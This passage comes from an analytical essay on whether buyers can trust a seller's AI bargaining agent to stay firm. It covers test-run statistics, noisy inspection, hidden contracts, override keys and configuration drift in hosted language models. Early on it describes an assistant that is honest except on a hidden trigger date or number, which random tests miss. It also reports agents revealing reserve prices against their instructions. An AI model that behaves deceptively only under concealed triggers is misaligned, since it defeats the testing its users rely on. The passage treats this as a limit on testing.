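If no run produces an exception, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the 95 per cent upper limit on the exception rate. To bring that limit down to 0.1 per cent, the buyer would need about 3,000 runs without an exception. The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular agent is below the limit. A buyer who had strong reasons to expect exceptions before the test should still be more doubtful than one who had none.

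The number of runs he needs depends on how much an exception would be worth. An offer of 10 is better for the buyer than an offer of 70 only if the agent accepts it more than a third of the time. Eight rejections in a row rule that out with the same confidence, because an agent that accepted a third of such offers would reject eight in a row only 3.9 per cent of the time. Alice, with her original payoffs, can profitably trust an assistant that betrays her less than 20 per cent of the time, and 14 runs without a betrayal would establish this. But if she lost 10,000 instead of 100 from a betrayal, trusting the assistant would be profitable only if it betrayed her less than about once in 400 runs, and she would need about 1,200 runs without a betrayal to establish that.

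These calculations apply only if the runs are independent. The tester has to erase the agent's memory after each run and let it make new random choices. If every run starts from the same seed and uses the same offer, all 300 will give the same result and provide no more evidence than one.

The tests also have to resemble the situations the agent will face. Suppose Alice's assistant is honest on every day except 29 February. If she runs it 300 times, each with a date chosen at random from a four-year period, there is an 81 per cent chance that none of the runs falls on that day. She could find the exception by testing every date, but only if she thought to vary the date. If the assistant is instead dishonest only when a message contains a particular eight-digit number, 300 random numbers have only about a three-in-a-million chance of including it. And if all her test messages contain the same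 number, and it isn't the trigger, even a million runs won't reveal the dishonesty.

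## How much doubt a visible commitment can survive

A buyer may not be quite sure that he faces a firm agent, and the effect on the price depends on the source of his doubt. One buyer may have run the seller's agent 3,000 times and still wonder whether that agent will be the one that answers his offer. Another may never have run it and may be relying on an inspector's word about how the seller set it up.

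### When the agent may have changed by accident

Suppose the buyer knows from thorough testing that the agent rejects any offer below the seller's demand, D. Between the test and the offer, a software update or a lost instruction may turn it into a flexible agent that accepts any offer of 10 or more. The match probability, m, is the chance that the agent hasn't changed in this way.

If the buyer offers D, either agent accepts and he keeps 100 − D. If he offers 10, only the flexible agent accepts, so he gets 90 with probability 1 − m, or 90(1 − m) on average. He meets the demand as long as 100 − D is at least 90(1 − m), so the highest demand he will meet is

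D = 10 + 90m.

The highest demand that survives is 91 when m is 0.9 and 55 when m is 0.5. It equals the seller's outside option of 10 plus a share m of the surplus, so each percentage point of doubt lowers it by 0.9. A demand of 70 needs an m of at least two-thirds, and a demand of 95 needs at least 94.4 per cent. If the seller demands 95 when m is 0.9, the buyer offers 10, and nine times in ten her agent rejects the offer and there is no deal.

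The formula is an illustration. It assumes that the buyer makes one offer, cares only about his average gain, and meets the demand if he is indifferent. It also assumes that both sides know m, that neither can change it, and that the agent that replaces the firm one is completely flexible.

Changing the last assumption matters most. If the altered agent still rejects anything below 40, the buyer can gain at most 60 by gambling, and the highest demand he will meet rises to 40 + 60m, or 70 when m is 0.5. An accident can also make the agent more stubborn. Suppose the seller demands 70, but one time in ten her agent rejects anything below 90. The buyer still offers 70, because that earns him 0.9 × 30 = 27 on average, while offering 90 would earn him only 10. One sale in ten then fails, although both sides wanted it.

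The seller may also misjudge how much the buyer doubts her. If she asks for slightly less than he would have paid, she loses the difference, but if she asks for slightly more, he offers 10. Suppose she thinks his estimate of m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so that the most he will pay is somewhere from 82 to 100. Her best demand is then 82. Raising it to 85 would give her a five-in-six chance of gaining 3 and a one-in-six chance of losing 72.

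Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, reaches a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model. Responders have fixed acceptance thresholds, and proposers follow rules for using what they learn about those thresholds. The more likely proposers are to receive correct information, the larger the responders' share.

### When the report of the seller's choice may be wrong

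An inspector's mistakes raise a different problem, because the seller chooses her policy knowing how the buyer will treat the inspector's report. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the follower (here, the buyer) observes eliminates the advantage of the leader (the seller).

The game in Huck and Müller's experiment shows why. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, in German marks.

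| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The incentives are the same as in Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's market game. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader acts aggressively, the follower gives way, and the leader gets 4.80. If the follower sees nothing, the leader acts moderately, the follower resists, and the leader gets 3.20.

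Suppose an inspector tells the follower what the leader chose, but gets it wrong one time in 100. If the follower is certain that she was aggressive and the inspector tells him "moderate", he assumes the inspector is mistaken and gives way anyway. But if he gives way whatever he hears, she can switch to being moderate and get 6.40. So in equilibrium he can't be certain that she was aggressive. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomises, he is certain that she was moderate and resists whatever he hears, so she has no reason to do anything else. Her commitment is then worth nothing, even if the inspector is wrong only one time in a million.

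Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation.

With Huck and Müller's payoffs and 1 per cent noise, the leader is aggressive 99 per cent of the time in this equilibrium. If the follower hears "moderate", the inspector is equally likely to have misreported an aggressive leader (0.99 × 0.01 of all cases) or correctly reported a moderate one (0.01 × 0.99). Giving way gains the follower 1.60 if the leader was aggressive and loses him 1.60 if she was moderate, so he is indifferent and willing to randomise.

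His odds of giving way must also make her indifferent between being aggressive and being moderate. Being moderate gains her 1.60 directly, and having him give way is worth 3.20 to her, so she is indifferent if being moderate makes him 50 percentage points less likely to give way. He always gives way when he hears "aggressive". If y is the probability that he gives way when he hears "moderate", he gives way to an aggressive leader with probability 0.99 + 0.01y and to a moderate one with probability 0.01 + 0.99y. The difference is 0.98(1 − y), which equals 0.5 when y is about 0.49. She averages 4.78, only 0.02 less than with perfect observation.

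The leader's advantage shrinks slowly as the noise grows, then disappears abruptly when noise exceeds 25 per cent. She averages 4.60 at 10 per cent noise and 4.00 at 25 per cent. Above that level, even a follower who believed every signal would not react strongly enough to keep her aggressive, and only the equilibrium worth 3.20 remains. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, found the same limit in Bagwell's own example, where an equilibrium with a high probability of commitment exists as long as the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time. He also found two other equilibria at 99 per cent accuracy, in which the leader seldom or never commits.

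A leader's commitment suffers less when reports of its choice sometimes fail to arrive than when they are sometimes false. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer consider a follower that either sees the leader's choice accurately or learns nothing, while the leader doesn't know which. In their market game, if the follower sees the choice at least three-quarters of the time, the leader gains nothing by switching to a moderate quantity, so it can commit without randomising. A follower that sees the switch knows it is real, because what it sees is always accurate.

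### The same argument applied to the seller

A tie in the seller's payoffs protects her from Bagwell's argument in the running example. If the buyer is certain that she chose the firm agent, he offers 70 whatever the inspector tells him. A flexible agent would also get 70, so she gains nothing by switching, and the firm agent and the offer of 70 remain an equilibrium. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that small noise always leaves at least one of the original outcomes nearly intact, but the result requires payoffs without such ties.

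The tie breaks if, as before, one buyer in 100 is careless and always offers 40. A firm agent loses 30 on that buyer, so if the other buyers ignore the inspector, the seller prefers a flexible agent and Bagwell's argument applies.

Randomising also helps the seller here. If the inspector is wrong one time in 100, she deploys the firm agent about 99.5 per cent of the time. When the inspector reports a flexible agent, he is right only one time in three. The buyer then earns 90/3 = 30 on average by offering 10, the same as by offering 70. If buyers who hear this report offer 10 about one time in 200 and 70 otherwise, the seller has no reason to deploy the flexible agent more often.

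Accidents can make this deliberate randomising unnecessary. Huck and Müller mention that in 1996 Adolph added accidental slips by the players to Bagwell's model. Suppose the seller always chooses the firm agent, but one agent in 50 has become flexible by accident, and the inspector examines the agent as it is when the buyer makes his offer. The inspector correctly reports a flexible agent in 1.98 per cent of all cases and mistakenly reports one in 0.98 per cent. Such a report is right about two times in three, so the buyer believes it and offers 10. A seller who deliberately chose a flexible agent would almost always get that offer, so she keeps to the firm one.

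Randomising doesn't always restore the leader's advantage. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, studied leaders who must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. In those games, no mixed equilibrium with imperfect observation comes close to the outcome with perfect observation.

### Accidental drift or a doubtful report

The formula D = 10 + 90m fits a buyer who has tested the agent himself and worries only that the software has drifted since. The drift is accidental, and the buyer's trust doesn't make it more likely. Bagwell's model fits a buyer who has only an imperfect report of what the owner chose. If the owner can secretly replace the agent after the test, m depends on her incentives, so the buyer can't treat it as a fixed number.

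A buyer who relies on an inspector also can't use the inspector's accuracy as m. Suppose one seller in ten has a firm agent, whatever buyers do, and an inspector classifies nine agents in ten correctly. Out of 100 agents, he reports 9 of the 10 firm ones as firm, but also 9 of the 90 flexible ones. An agent he reports as firm therefore has only a one-half probability of being firm. The buyer will pay at most 55, rather than the 91 that the formula gives for m = 0.9. For the buyer to pay 70, the inspector would have to be right about 95 per cent of the time.

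### How people respond to unreliable signals

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction by adding noise to the game in the table above. Each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The experimenters then wrote the choice on the outside of the envelope, correctly or incorrectly depending on the chip. The follower had to respond before opening the envelope. Twenty leaders played at each level of noise, meeting a new follower in each of five rounds. The table shows how many leaders were aggressive.

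| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

(The text of the 1998 working paper gives the share of moderate leaders in round one as 30 per cent with low noise and 50 per cent with high noise, where its table implies 35 and 65. The test statistic in the text matches the table.)

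Bagwell's prediction was most accurate at the start. With 10 per cent noise, 13 of 20 leaders were moderate in the first round, but by the fifth round 14 were aggressive, as many as with no noise. In an extra session with 10 per cent noise and ten rounds, 3 of 11 leaders were aggressive in the first round and 9 in each of the last three. The same two people stayed moderate in those last rounds because, they explained, it seemed less risky. Huck and Müller also concluded, in the version they published in 2000, that experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted.

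More leaders were aggressive with 1 per cent noise (19) than with none (14), but this does not show that a little noise strengthens commitment. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, think the players without noise understood the game by the second round and got bored. Some then switched for variety, and only 3 of the 23 moderate choices in that group followed a bad experience with being aggressive.

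The leaders' behaviour in the last rounds is consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, but the followers seem to have used the simpler rule of believing the envelope. When it read "aggressive", they resisted only about one time in 13. When it read "moderate", they gave way in 10 of 84 cases in the two sessions with 10 per cent noise, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts three in eight. If followers believe every envelope at that level of noise, an aggressive leader averages 4.48 and a moderate one 3.52, so leaders had a good reason to learn to commit.

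### Visible commitments in bargaining experiments

In Huck and Müller's market game, followers chose between two responses. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, ran an experiment much closer to the running example. A proposer and a responder had €12 to divide. If they made no deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to reject anything below a chosen amount. The proposer saw that amount before making his offer, and she could not go back on it, so there was no doubt about her commitment. A selfish responder facing a selfish proposer should have demanded €10.

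None of the responders did, and their commitments clustered around €6, an even split of the whole amount. Being able to commit still helped them. By the last of the 16 rounds, responders earned an estimated €5.90 when they could commit and €3.60 when they couldn't. Pairs were also about 21 percentage points more likely to reach a deal when the responder could commit. Chlaß and Miettinen don't think a taste for equal shares fully explains the modest demands, because proposers in the ordinary ultimatum game, who had almost the same power, asked for much more. They suggest that responders left proposers some room because people react badly when someone takes away their options.

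In another version, both sides could commit at the same time. By the end, nearly everyone committed to €5 or €6, and the incompatible commitments that theorists fear in this situation had almost disappeared.

The bargainer who faces a demand also limits how large it can be. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) let proposers see, for free, the smallest offer the responder would accept. Many chose not to look, and most of those who did look refused to offer more than half. A 2001 experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy let responders bargain through a delegate whose pay scheme the proposer could see. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) reports that this raised the responders' share from 39.2 to 48.8 per cent. No responder chose the scheme that is best in theory, which pays the delegate only for winning the largest possible share.

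People also seem to learn that a commitment has to be visible. In Poulsen's experiment, as in Poulsen and Roos's, players could commit to not seeing the other side's demand. When the other side knew what they had decided, the proportion who chose to look fell from over 60 per cent to under 15 per cent over 15 rounds. When the other side didn't know, 81.8 per cent chose to look. They were right to, because a secret decision not to look could not have influenced the demand.

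In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) varied the probability that the second player would see the first player's demand. The first player knew only this probability when making the demand. A second player who saw the demand could accept or reject it, while one who didn't had to name a demand of his own. As theory predicts, when the demand was less likely to be seen, first players demanded less and second players who hadn't seen it demanded more.

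If human buyers generally refuse to pay more than half, a seller who bargains with them may lose little from moderate doubt about her agent. In the running example, a buyer who will never pay more than 50 accepts a demand of 50 as long as m is at least 44 per cent, and a higher m would not get the seller any more from him. A software agent that buys for a human owner may pay more than half, in which case the limit is again 10 + 90m.

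## Owners who can secretly replace or overrule the agent

A seller who can replace her agent after the buyer has tested it controls the match probability, m. The buyer then has to consider what she would gain from a swap, which depends on whether she can still make one after seeing his offer.

### A swap before the offer

Suppose the buyer has tested a firm agent, which rejects anything below 70, and the seller can secretly replace it with a flexible one before the buyer's offer arrives. If he offers 70 or more, both agents accept. If he offers 50, the flexible agent gets her 50, while the firm one leaves her with her outside option of 10. If he offers 10, she gets 10 with either agent. The flexible agent never does worse, and it does better against every offer between 10 and 70, so it *weakly dominates* the firm one. A buyer who expects her to make the switch for that reason offers 10, whatever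 he saw in the test.

The firm agent and the offer of 70 are still a Nash equilibrium, because the flexible agent would help the seller only if the offer were low, and the offer is 70.

This equilibrium matters little by itself. It existed before the seller committed to anything, and the test gives the buyer no new reason to expect it rather than the one in which he offers 10. It also depends on an exact tie. If one buyer in 100 carelessly offers 40, the flexible agent earns the seller an extra 0.3 per sale on average, which breaks the tie.

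A small obstacle to swapping can break the tie in the firm agent's favour. Suppose a secret swap costs the seller 1 in a programmer's time. A buyer who knows he faces one of these two agents will offer either 10 or 70, because the firm agent would reject anything in between and the flexible one would accept 10. The swap gains the seller nothing against either offer and costs her 1, so she keeps the firm agent. The buyer can work this out, so he offers 70. If one buyer in 100 is careless, any cost above 0.3 is enough to deter the swap.

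An occasional late check has the same effect. Suppose one time in 100 the buyer sees the deployed agent after the seller's last chance to swap, and offers the least the agent will accept. On those occasions the firm agent earns the seller 70 instead of 10, an average gain of 0.6, which is twice what she loses to the careless buyer.

### Negotiators with hidden instructions

Economists have studied the same problem with human agents, such as lawyers and sales staff, whose contracts the other side can't see. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts don't change the Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows both that the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting an agent to serve the owner's interests. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, note that critics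 cite Katz for the broader claim that a hidden contract can't commit anyone.

Katz thought that these conditions typically fail. When they do, a clause the owner writes only to motivate her agent, or to share risk with him, can also commit him against outsiders. For example, an owner who can't watch her negotiator might pay him a commission only on the part of the price above 65, so that he works for a good price. He then has no financial reason to accept 50, and a buyer who knows how such negotiators are usually paid can guess this without seeing the contract.

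Even when Katz's conditions hold, his result allows many prices in the running example, because every price from 10 to 100 is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Subgame perfection ruled out all but 10 because the seller would accept any higher offer once it was made, but a negotiator with his own contract might refuse one.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, illustrate this with a game in which a proposer has $6 to divide and offers a responder either $1 or $5. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she answered in person, she would accept $1, so the proposer would offer $1. But she can hire a negotiator to answer for her. Under a tough contract, the negotiator earns his fee only by rejecting $1 or accepting $5. Under a weak one, he earns it by accepting either offer. The proposer sees that she has hired a negotiator but doesn't see the contract.

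If the proposer offers $5, he keeps $1 for certain. If he offers $1, he keeps $5 when the contract is weak and nothing when it is tough. He therefore offers $5 if he thinks the contract is at least 80 per cent likely to be tough. In one equilibrium he thinks so, and the responder hires a tough negotiator. In another she hires nobody, because he would treat any negotiator as probably weak. Koçkesen and Ok prove more generally that a hidden contract can support any Nash equilibrium that gives the hirer at least what she would get by bargaining herself, provided that hiring is cheap enough and the other side acts in its own interest at every point.

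Koçkesen and Ok argue that a proposer who meets a negotiator should expect him to have a tough contract. A responder who hires a weak negotiator and gets $1 has wasted the fee, since she could have had the $1 without him. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction, and Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues gave it only mixed support. The reasoning is also less convincing for software, because a seller may use an agent simply to save time, so a buyer who meets one can't conclude that she paid for toughness.

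The effect of a hidden contract also depends on the order of moves. If both sides choose at once and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, Koçkesen and Ok find that a hidden contract changes nothing. If one company chooses its output before the other, the follower generally gains by hiring an agent, but the leader doesn't. The seller in the running example is a follower because she responds to an offer.

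According to *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997), the benefit also depends on whether the owner gives her agent a pay scheme or direct instructions, whether the situation can repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. The chance of observation also matters in Koçkesen and Ok's game, where the equilibrium with the tough negotiator survives repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies if there is any chance, however small, that the proposer sees the contract, but not otherwise. The seller's firm agent benefited from a one-in-100 check for the same reason.

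Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extended the analysis to games in which both sides can hire agents. When both do, the possible outcomes include every Nash equilibrium that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself. In the running example, any price between 10 and 100 is possible, so the theory makes no useful prediction.

Experimental evidence suggests that people don't assume a hidden contract is tough. Poulsen reports that responders in Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum experiment gained from a delegate whose pay scheme proposers could see. Fershtman and Gneezy found that when proposers couldn't see the scheme, using a delegate reduced the responder's share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a bad offer. Koçkesen and Ok object that this doesn't test their theory, partly because the player who delegated couldn't choose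 to play in person, so using a delegate revealed nothing about the contract. Still, a seller who keeps her agent's instructions secret can't count on buyers to assume the instructions are tough.

Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate themselves. Since a proposer moves first, he doesn't need a delegate to commit him, so delegation evidently affects bargaining by more than commitment alone.

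### Rewriting the contract after a low offer

A hidden contract has commitment value only if it is still in force when the negotiator answers the offer. Koçkesen and Ok accept that if the owner and the negotiator have the same information and can renegotiate at no cost, the contract commits nobody, even if the other side has read it.

Suppose the seller promises her negotiator a fee of 1 if he refuses every offer below 70 and accepts all others. The buyer reads the contract and offers 50 anyway. If the negotiator refuses, he gets his fee and the seller is left with 9. If she promises him 2 to accept instead, she is left with 48. They both gain by replacing the old contract, so they do. The buyer can foresee this and offers 10.

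Renegotiation has to be expensive to prevent this. If it costs the seller 25, she will accept any offer of at least 35, so the buyer offers 35. A demand of 70 is safe only if renegotiation costs at least 60, the same as the penalty she needed when she made a bet. Before the buyer made an offer, a cost of 1 was enough to stop her from swapping agents, because she had no low offer to accept. Once the buyer offers 50, she gains 40 by accepting.

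Renegotiation can also fail if the person who has to agree to it doesn't know what the buyer offered. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009) analyse this case in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, and their idea carries over to the running example. Suppose an insurer promises to pay the seller 60 if she fails to sell. Refusing an offer now leaves her with 10 + 60 = 70, so she accepts only offers of 70 or more. The buyer offers 70, and the insurer pays nothing.

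If the buyer offers 50 instead, the insurer would be willing to pay her 30 to accept it. She would have 80, and he would save 30. But if he can't see the offer, he has to rely on her word that it was 50. A seller offered 70 would also claim it was 50, to collect 30 on a sale she was going to make anyway. An insurer who suspects this refuses to change the contract, and the seller turns down the 50. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that contracts of this kind can support every possible offer in a simple ultimatum game.

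This works only if the insurer can never verify the offer. Software makes that harder to ensure, because the seller could forward the insurer a digitally signed copy. The buyer would willingly help, since he also wants the seller to accept.

Hiding the other side's move doesn't protect every commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen's counterexample is a version of the "battle of the sexes", in which a man and a woman prefer different places but would rather be together. The man chooses first, and the woman wants to commit to her own favourite whatever he does. Her contract pays a third party the same amount wherever the man goes, because she is supposed to go to her favourite in either case. If the man chooses his own favourite, she can offer the third party a little more to release her. Accepting benefits the third party wherever the man has gone, so the third party doesn't need to know the man's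 choice.

Gerratana and Koçkesen describe two earlier models in which other gaps in information protect a contract. In Mathias Dewatripont's 1988 model, a company signs a contract with its union, and a potential competitor sees it before deciding whether to enter the market. The union can propose a new contract after the competitor decides, but by then the company knows something relevant to its profits that the union doesn't, so the original contract can still deter entry. In 1995, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied public contracts that the parties can secretly rewrite before the game begins and before the agent learns some relevant information. Whether the public contract still has any effect depends on how each side's actions influence the other's profits and best response.

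### Updates, override keys and human approval

An owner can change a software agent's instructions without persuading or paying it. If she can see the buyer's offer and change the agent's answer while the offer is still open, she will accept 50. The buyer therefore offers 10, however firm the agent was when he tested it. This holds whether she would install an update, edit the agent's instructions or use an override key, even if she has never done so before.

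An update threatens the seller's commitment less if it is slow. If replacing the agent takes a day and offers expire after an hour, she can't replace it in response to an offer, only in advance. But a buyer who can set his own deadline will give her a week, because he wants her to have time to overrule the agent. He could also repeat a low offer after the update. Slow updates therefore protect the seller's commitment only if a platform or another outsider limits how long offers stay open and prevents buyers from repeating them.

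An owner with an override key may not always be watching. Suppose that with probability q she sees a refused offer in time to reverse the refusal. An offer of 10 then earns the buyer 90q on average, so he prefers to offer 70 if q is less than a third. This is the same calculation as for an agent that changes by accident, with 1 − q in place of m. But q can rise when low offers arrive, because the seller can decide to watch more closely and a buyer who has just made a low offer can phone her.

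A company may also require a person to approve each deal. If that person can only veto deals the agent has accepted, the agent stays firm, because it rejects the offer of 50 before anyone can approve it. In longer talks, the buyer might worry about the veto, since the seller could reject 70 and ask for 80 once she knows he will pay 70. But in the running example, a veto would end the talks and leave her with 10, so she approves the deal. If the person can also reverse refusals, the agent's firmness no longer helps the seller, because someone free to choose on her behalf will take 50 over 10.

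The seller could also bypass the agent. If the agent refuses an offer of 50 and she then phones the buyer and sells to him for 50, the agent has still followed its tested policy exactly, and m was 1 throughout. To be committed, she has to rule out selling to this buyer by any other route.

### Giving up the power to intervene

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits its owner. Making the instructions irreversible is difficult because the buyer and the seller both want to change them after a low offer. If the agent refuses 50, its owner gets 10 and the other party gets nothing, whereas overruling it would give them 50 each. A contract between the two would not bind the owner, because parties to an ordinary contract can usually cancel it by agreement. The owner needs a device that the two cannot undo even together.

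One candidate is a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many independent computers so that no single owner can normally edit it. The seller could transfer the asset to a program that releases it only for 70 or more. This works best for assets that exist only on the ledger, because a seller with a house, for example, may still be able to transfer it through the ordinary land registry. The program may also be easier to change than it looks, because developers sometimes have a permanent program pass requests to a replaceable one so that they can fix mistakes.

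Code that can't be changed makes mistakes permanent. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, to take about a third of its money. Nobody could edit the program to stop this. Most of the network eventually switched to an altered version of the ledger that returned the money, but a seller could not expect the network to do that for one bad sale.

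Another option is to leave the keys needed to change the agent in escrow with a neutral holder until the talks end. As with Schelling's bet, the parties may be able to buy the holder off, so he protects a demand of 70 only if he would lose at least 60 by releasing the keys. An established firm might lose far more than that if its clients found out, but much less if it could release the keys secretly. Dividing the keys among several holders makes a secret release harder, because more people have to agree to it.

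The seller could instead deposit money that she forfeits if she changes or bypasses the agent before a fixed date. The deposit has to be at least 60 to protect a demand of 70, and someone has to be able to detect a secret replacement. The forfeited money must not go to the buyer, because he could then offer 10 and promise to give it back.

A seller can correct a mistake by forfeiting her deposit, but a deposit just large enough to protect her demand can wipe out the gain from the correction. Suppose that deposit is 60, and she types 700 instead of 70, so her agent refuses every realistic offer. If she forfeits the 60 to correct the mistake and then sells for 70, she is left with 10, the same as she would have had without a sale.

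An unchangeable agent may still be worth the risk. If a firm one has a one-in-ten chance of making a mistake that blocks the sale, the seller expects 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64, compared with 10 from a flexible agent. But a 6 per cent chance that the agent agrees to terms that cost her 1,000 would cancel the whole gain of 60 from being firm.

She can guard against some of these disasters by keeping only the power to switch the agent off. Ending the talks leaves her with 10 and doesn't let her accept 50, so the buyer still has to offer 70. But she must not be able to switch off the firm agent and then sell to him through a flexible one. A waiting period would prevent this if it were long enough to make him prefer paying 70 now. If each week of delay reduces his remaining gain by a tenth and he expects to pay 10 afterwards, the period has to be at least 11 weeks.

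## Why a deployed agent may differ from the tested one

A seller who honestly gives up the power to overrule her agent may still deploy one that behaves differently from the agent the buyer tested. If the deployed agent runs on a language model, its answer to an offer of 50 depends on many parts of the system, and she controls only some of them. The company that hosts the model can change others without telling her.

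### The parts of a bargaining agent

A model's weights determine its general abilities and habits, including how reliably it follows instructions. The configuration is everything else that shapes the agent's behaviour. The same weights can produce a firm or flexible agent, depending on the configuration.

A host can store the weights at reduced precision, with fewer digits for each number, to make the model cheaper to run. This slightly changes the model's calculations, which may change its answer when two options were almost equally likely. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that host other developers' models, and only Together AI disclosed the precision it uses. Together and another host, Groq, both offer OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, so a buyer who tests that model on one service may not be testing exactly what the seller runs on the other.

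A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and drawing one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the agent rejects an offer of 60 with 95 per cent probability and accepts it with 5 per cent, odds of 19 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so the probability of acceptance falls to about 0.3 per cent. Doubling it takes their square root, so the probability rises to about 19 per cent. Even at the lowest temperature, a hosted agent isn't fully predictable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that identical requests can produce slightly different probabilities, because a host processes each one alongside other customers' requests and may use different chips.

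The table lists the main parts and whether a buyer who has access to the public model can reproduce them.

| Part | What it can change | Can the buyer reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Bargaining skill, habits, obedience to instructions | Yes, if the developer publishes them; otherwise he can only use the hosted model |
| Numerical precision | Close decisions | Only if the host discloses it |
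| Sampling settings | How often the agent departs from its likeliest answer | Yes, if he knows them, but not the individual random draws |
| Owner's instructions | Price limit, opening demand, concessions, tone | No |
| Memory of earlier deals | What the agent expects from this buyer or this market | No |
| Tools | Facts the agent can look up, such as rival offers, and actions it can take | Partly; he may have the same tool but not the seller's data |
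| Surrounding software | How much of the talks the model sees, and whether a fixed rule can block a deal | Only if the seller shares it |
| Routing between models | Which model answers a particular message | No, unless the host or the seller reveals it |

The price limit is usually in the private part of the agent, either in the owner's instructions or in a short program that approves the price. A buyer with the public model can therefore learn how such agents haggle, but not whether this one stops at 70 or at 40. To find out, he has to run the seller's complete agent, but she may not want to hand over instructions and memories that contain her other customers' prices. She could instead let him use a test copy on her servers, but then he has to trust her to configure it like the deployed agent.

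*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that seller agents running on three of OpenAI's smaller models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early in negotiations, despite instructions not to.

### How much the settings matter

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents to see which of an owner's choices affect the outcome. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity of goods and a payment, for at most ten rounds. The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each agent's instructions gave it a patience level, the share of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. An agent with a patience of 0.9 loses 10 per cent of the remaining value per round, and one with 0.4 loses 60 per cent.

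Changing the two sides' patience shifted a large share of the gain between them. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers with a patience of 0.9 facing sellers with 0.4 got 70.9 per cent of the gain. With the values swapped, buyers got 40.2 per cent. Game theory predicts a wider gap, with buyers getting about 91 and 13 per cent. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could trace to the factors they varied.

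An owner can write any patience level into her agent's instructions, regardless of how patient she is. For a seller whose true level was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the most when instructed that it was 0.9. However, each agent always knew the other's level, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a seller secretly changed hers after a test. The buyer's agent would then have no reason to concede sooner.

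The surrounding software had a smaller and less consistent effect. When the agents could exchange only numbers, buyers running on GPT-5-mini raised their share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent against copies of themselves. With Google's two newer models, the split shifted in the sellers' favour, and five of the nine models showed no detectable shift.

To save money, a host or owner may route some of an agent's messages to a cheaper model. Liang and Xu did not test routing, but two of their pairings suggest how much a seller could lose from it. A buyer running on GPT-5.2 got 37.9 per cent of the gain when the seller ran on the same model, and 52.3 per cent when the seller ran on the smaller GPT-5-mini. If a router replaced the seller's model during the talks, she could lose up to 14 percentage points even if nobody changed her instructions.

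Some models also follow instructions more reliably than others. Liang and Xu told every agent to reject any deal that would lose it money. The three most advanced models always obeyed when they faced copies of themselves, but negotiations between the three weakest ended in a loss for one side 19.2 per cent of the time. The weakest models would probably break a simple price limit less often, because comparing an offer with 70 is easier than working out the expected profit from uncertain sales. Still, a seller who writes "reject below 70" in her instructions is relying on the model to obey, which she would not have to do if she put the rule in code.

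In an example from outside bargaining, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model, announced together in September 2026. The test, one of ARC Prize's reasoning tests for AI, consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes back its moves. The model scored 62.7 per cent with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

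The run with the higher score also used a lower reasoning-effort setting, so the harness was not the only difference. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the scores were still 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Game scores don't measure firmness about prices, but an agent in a long negotiation also depends on which messages its software keeps. If the software drops the early ones, the agent may no longer have the reasons it gave for refusing 60.

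### Models that change under the same name

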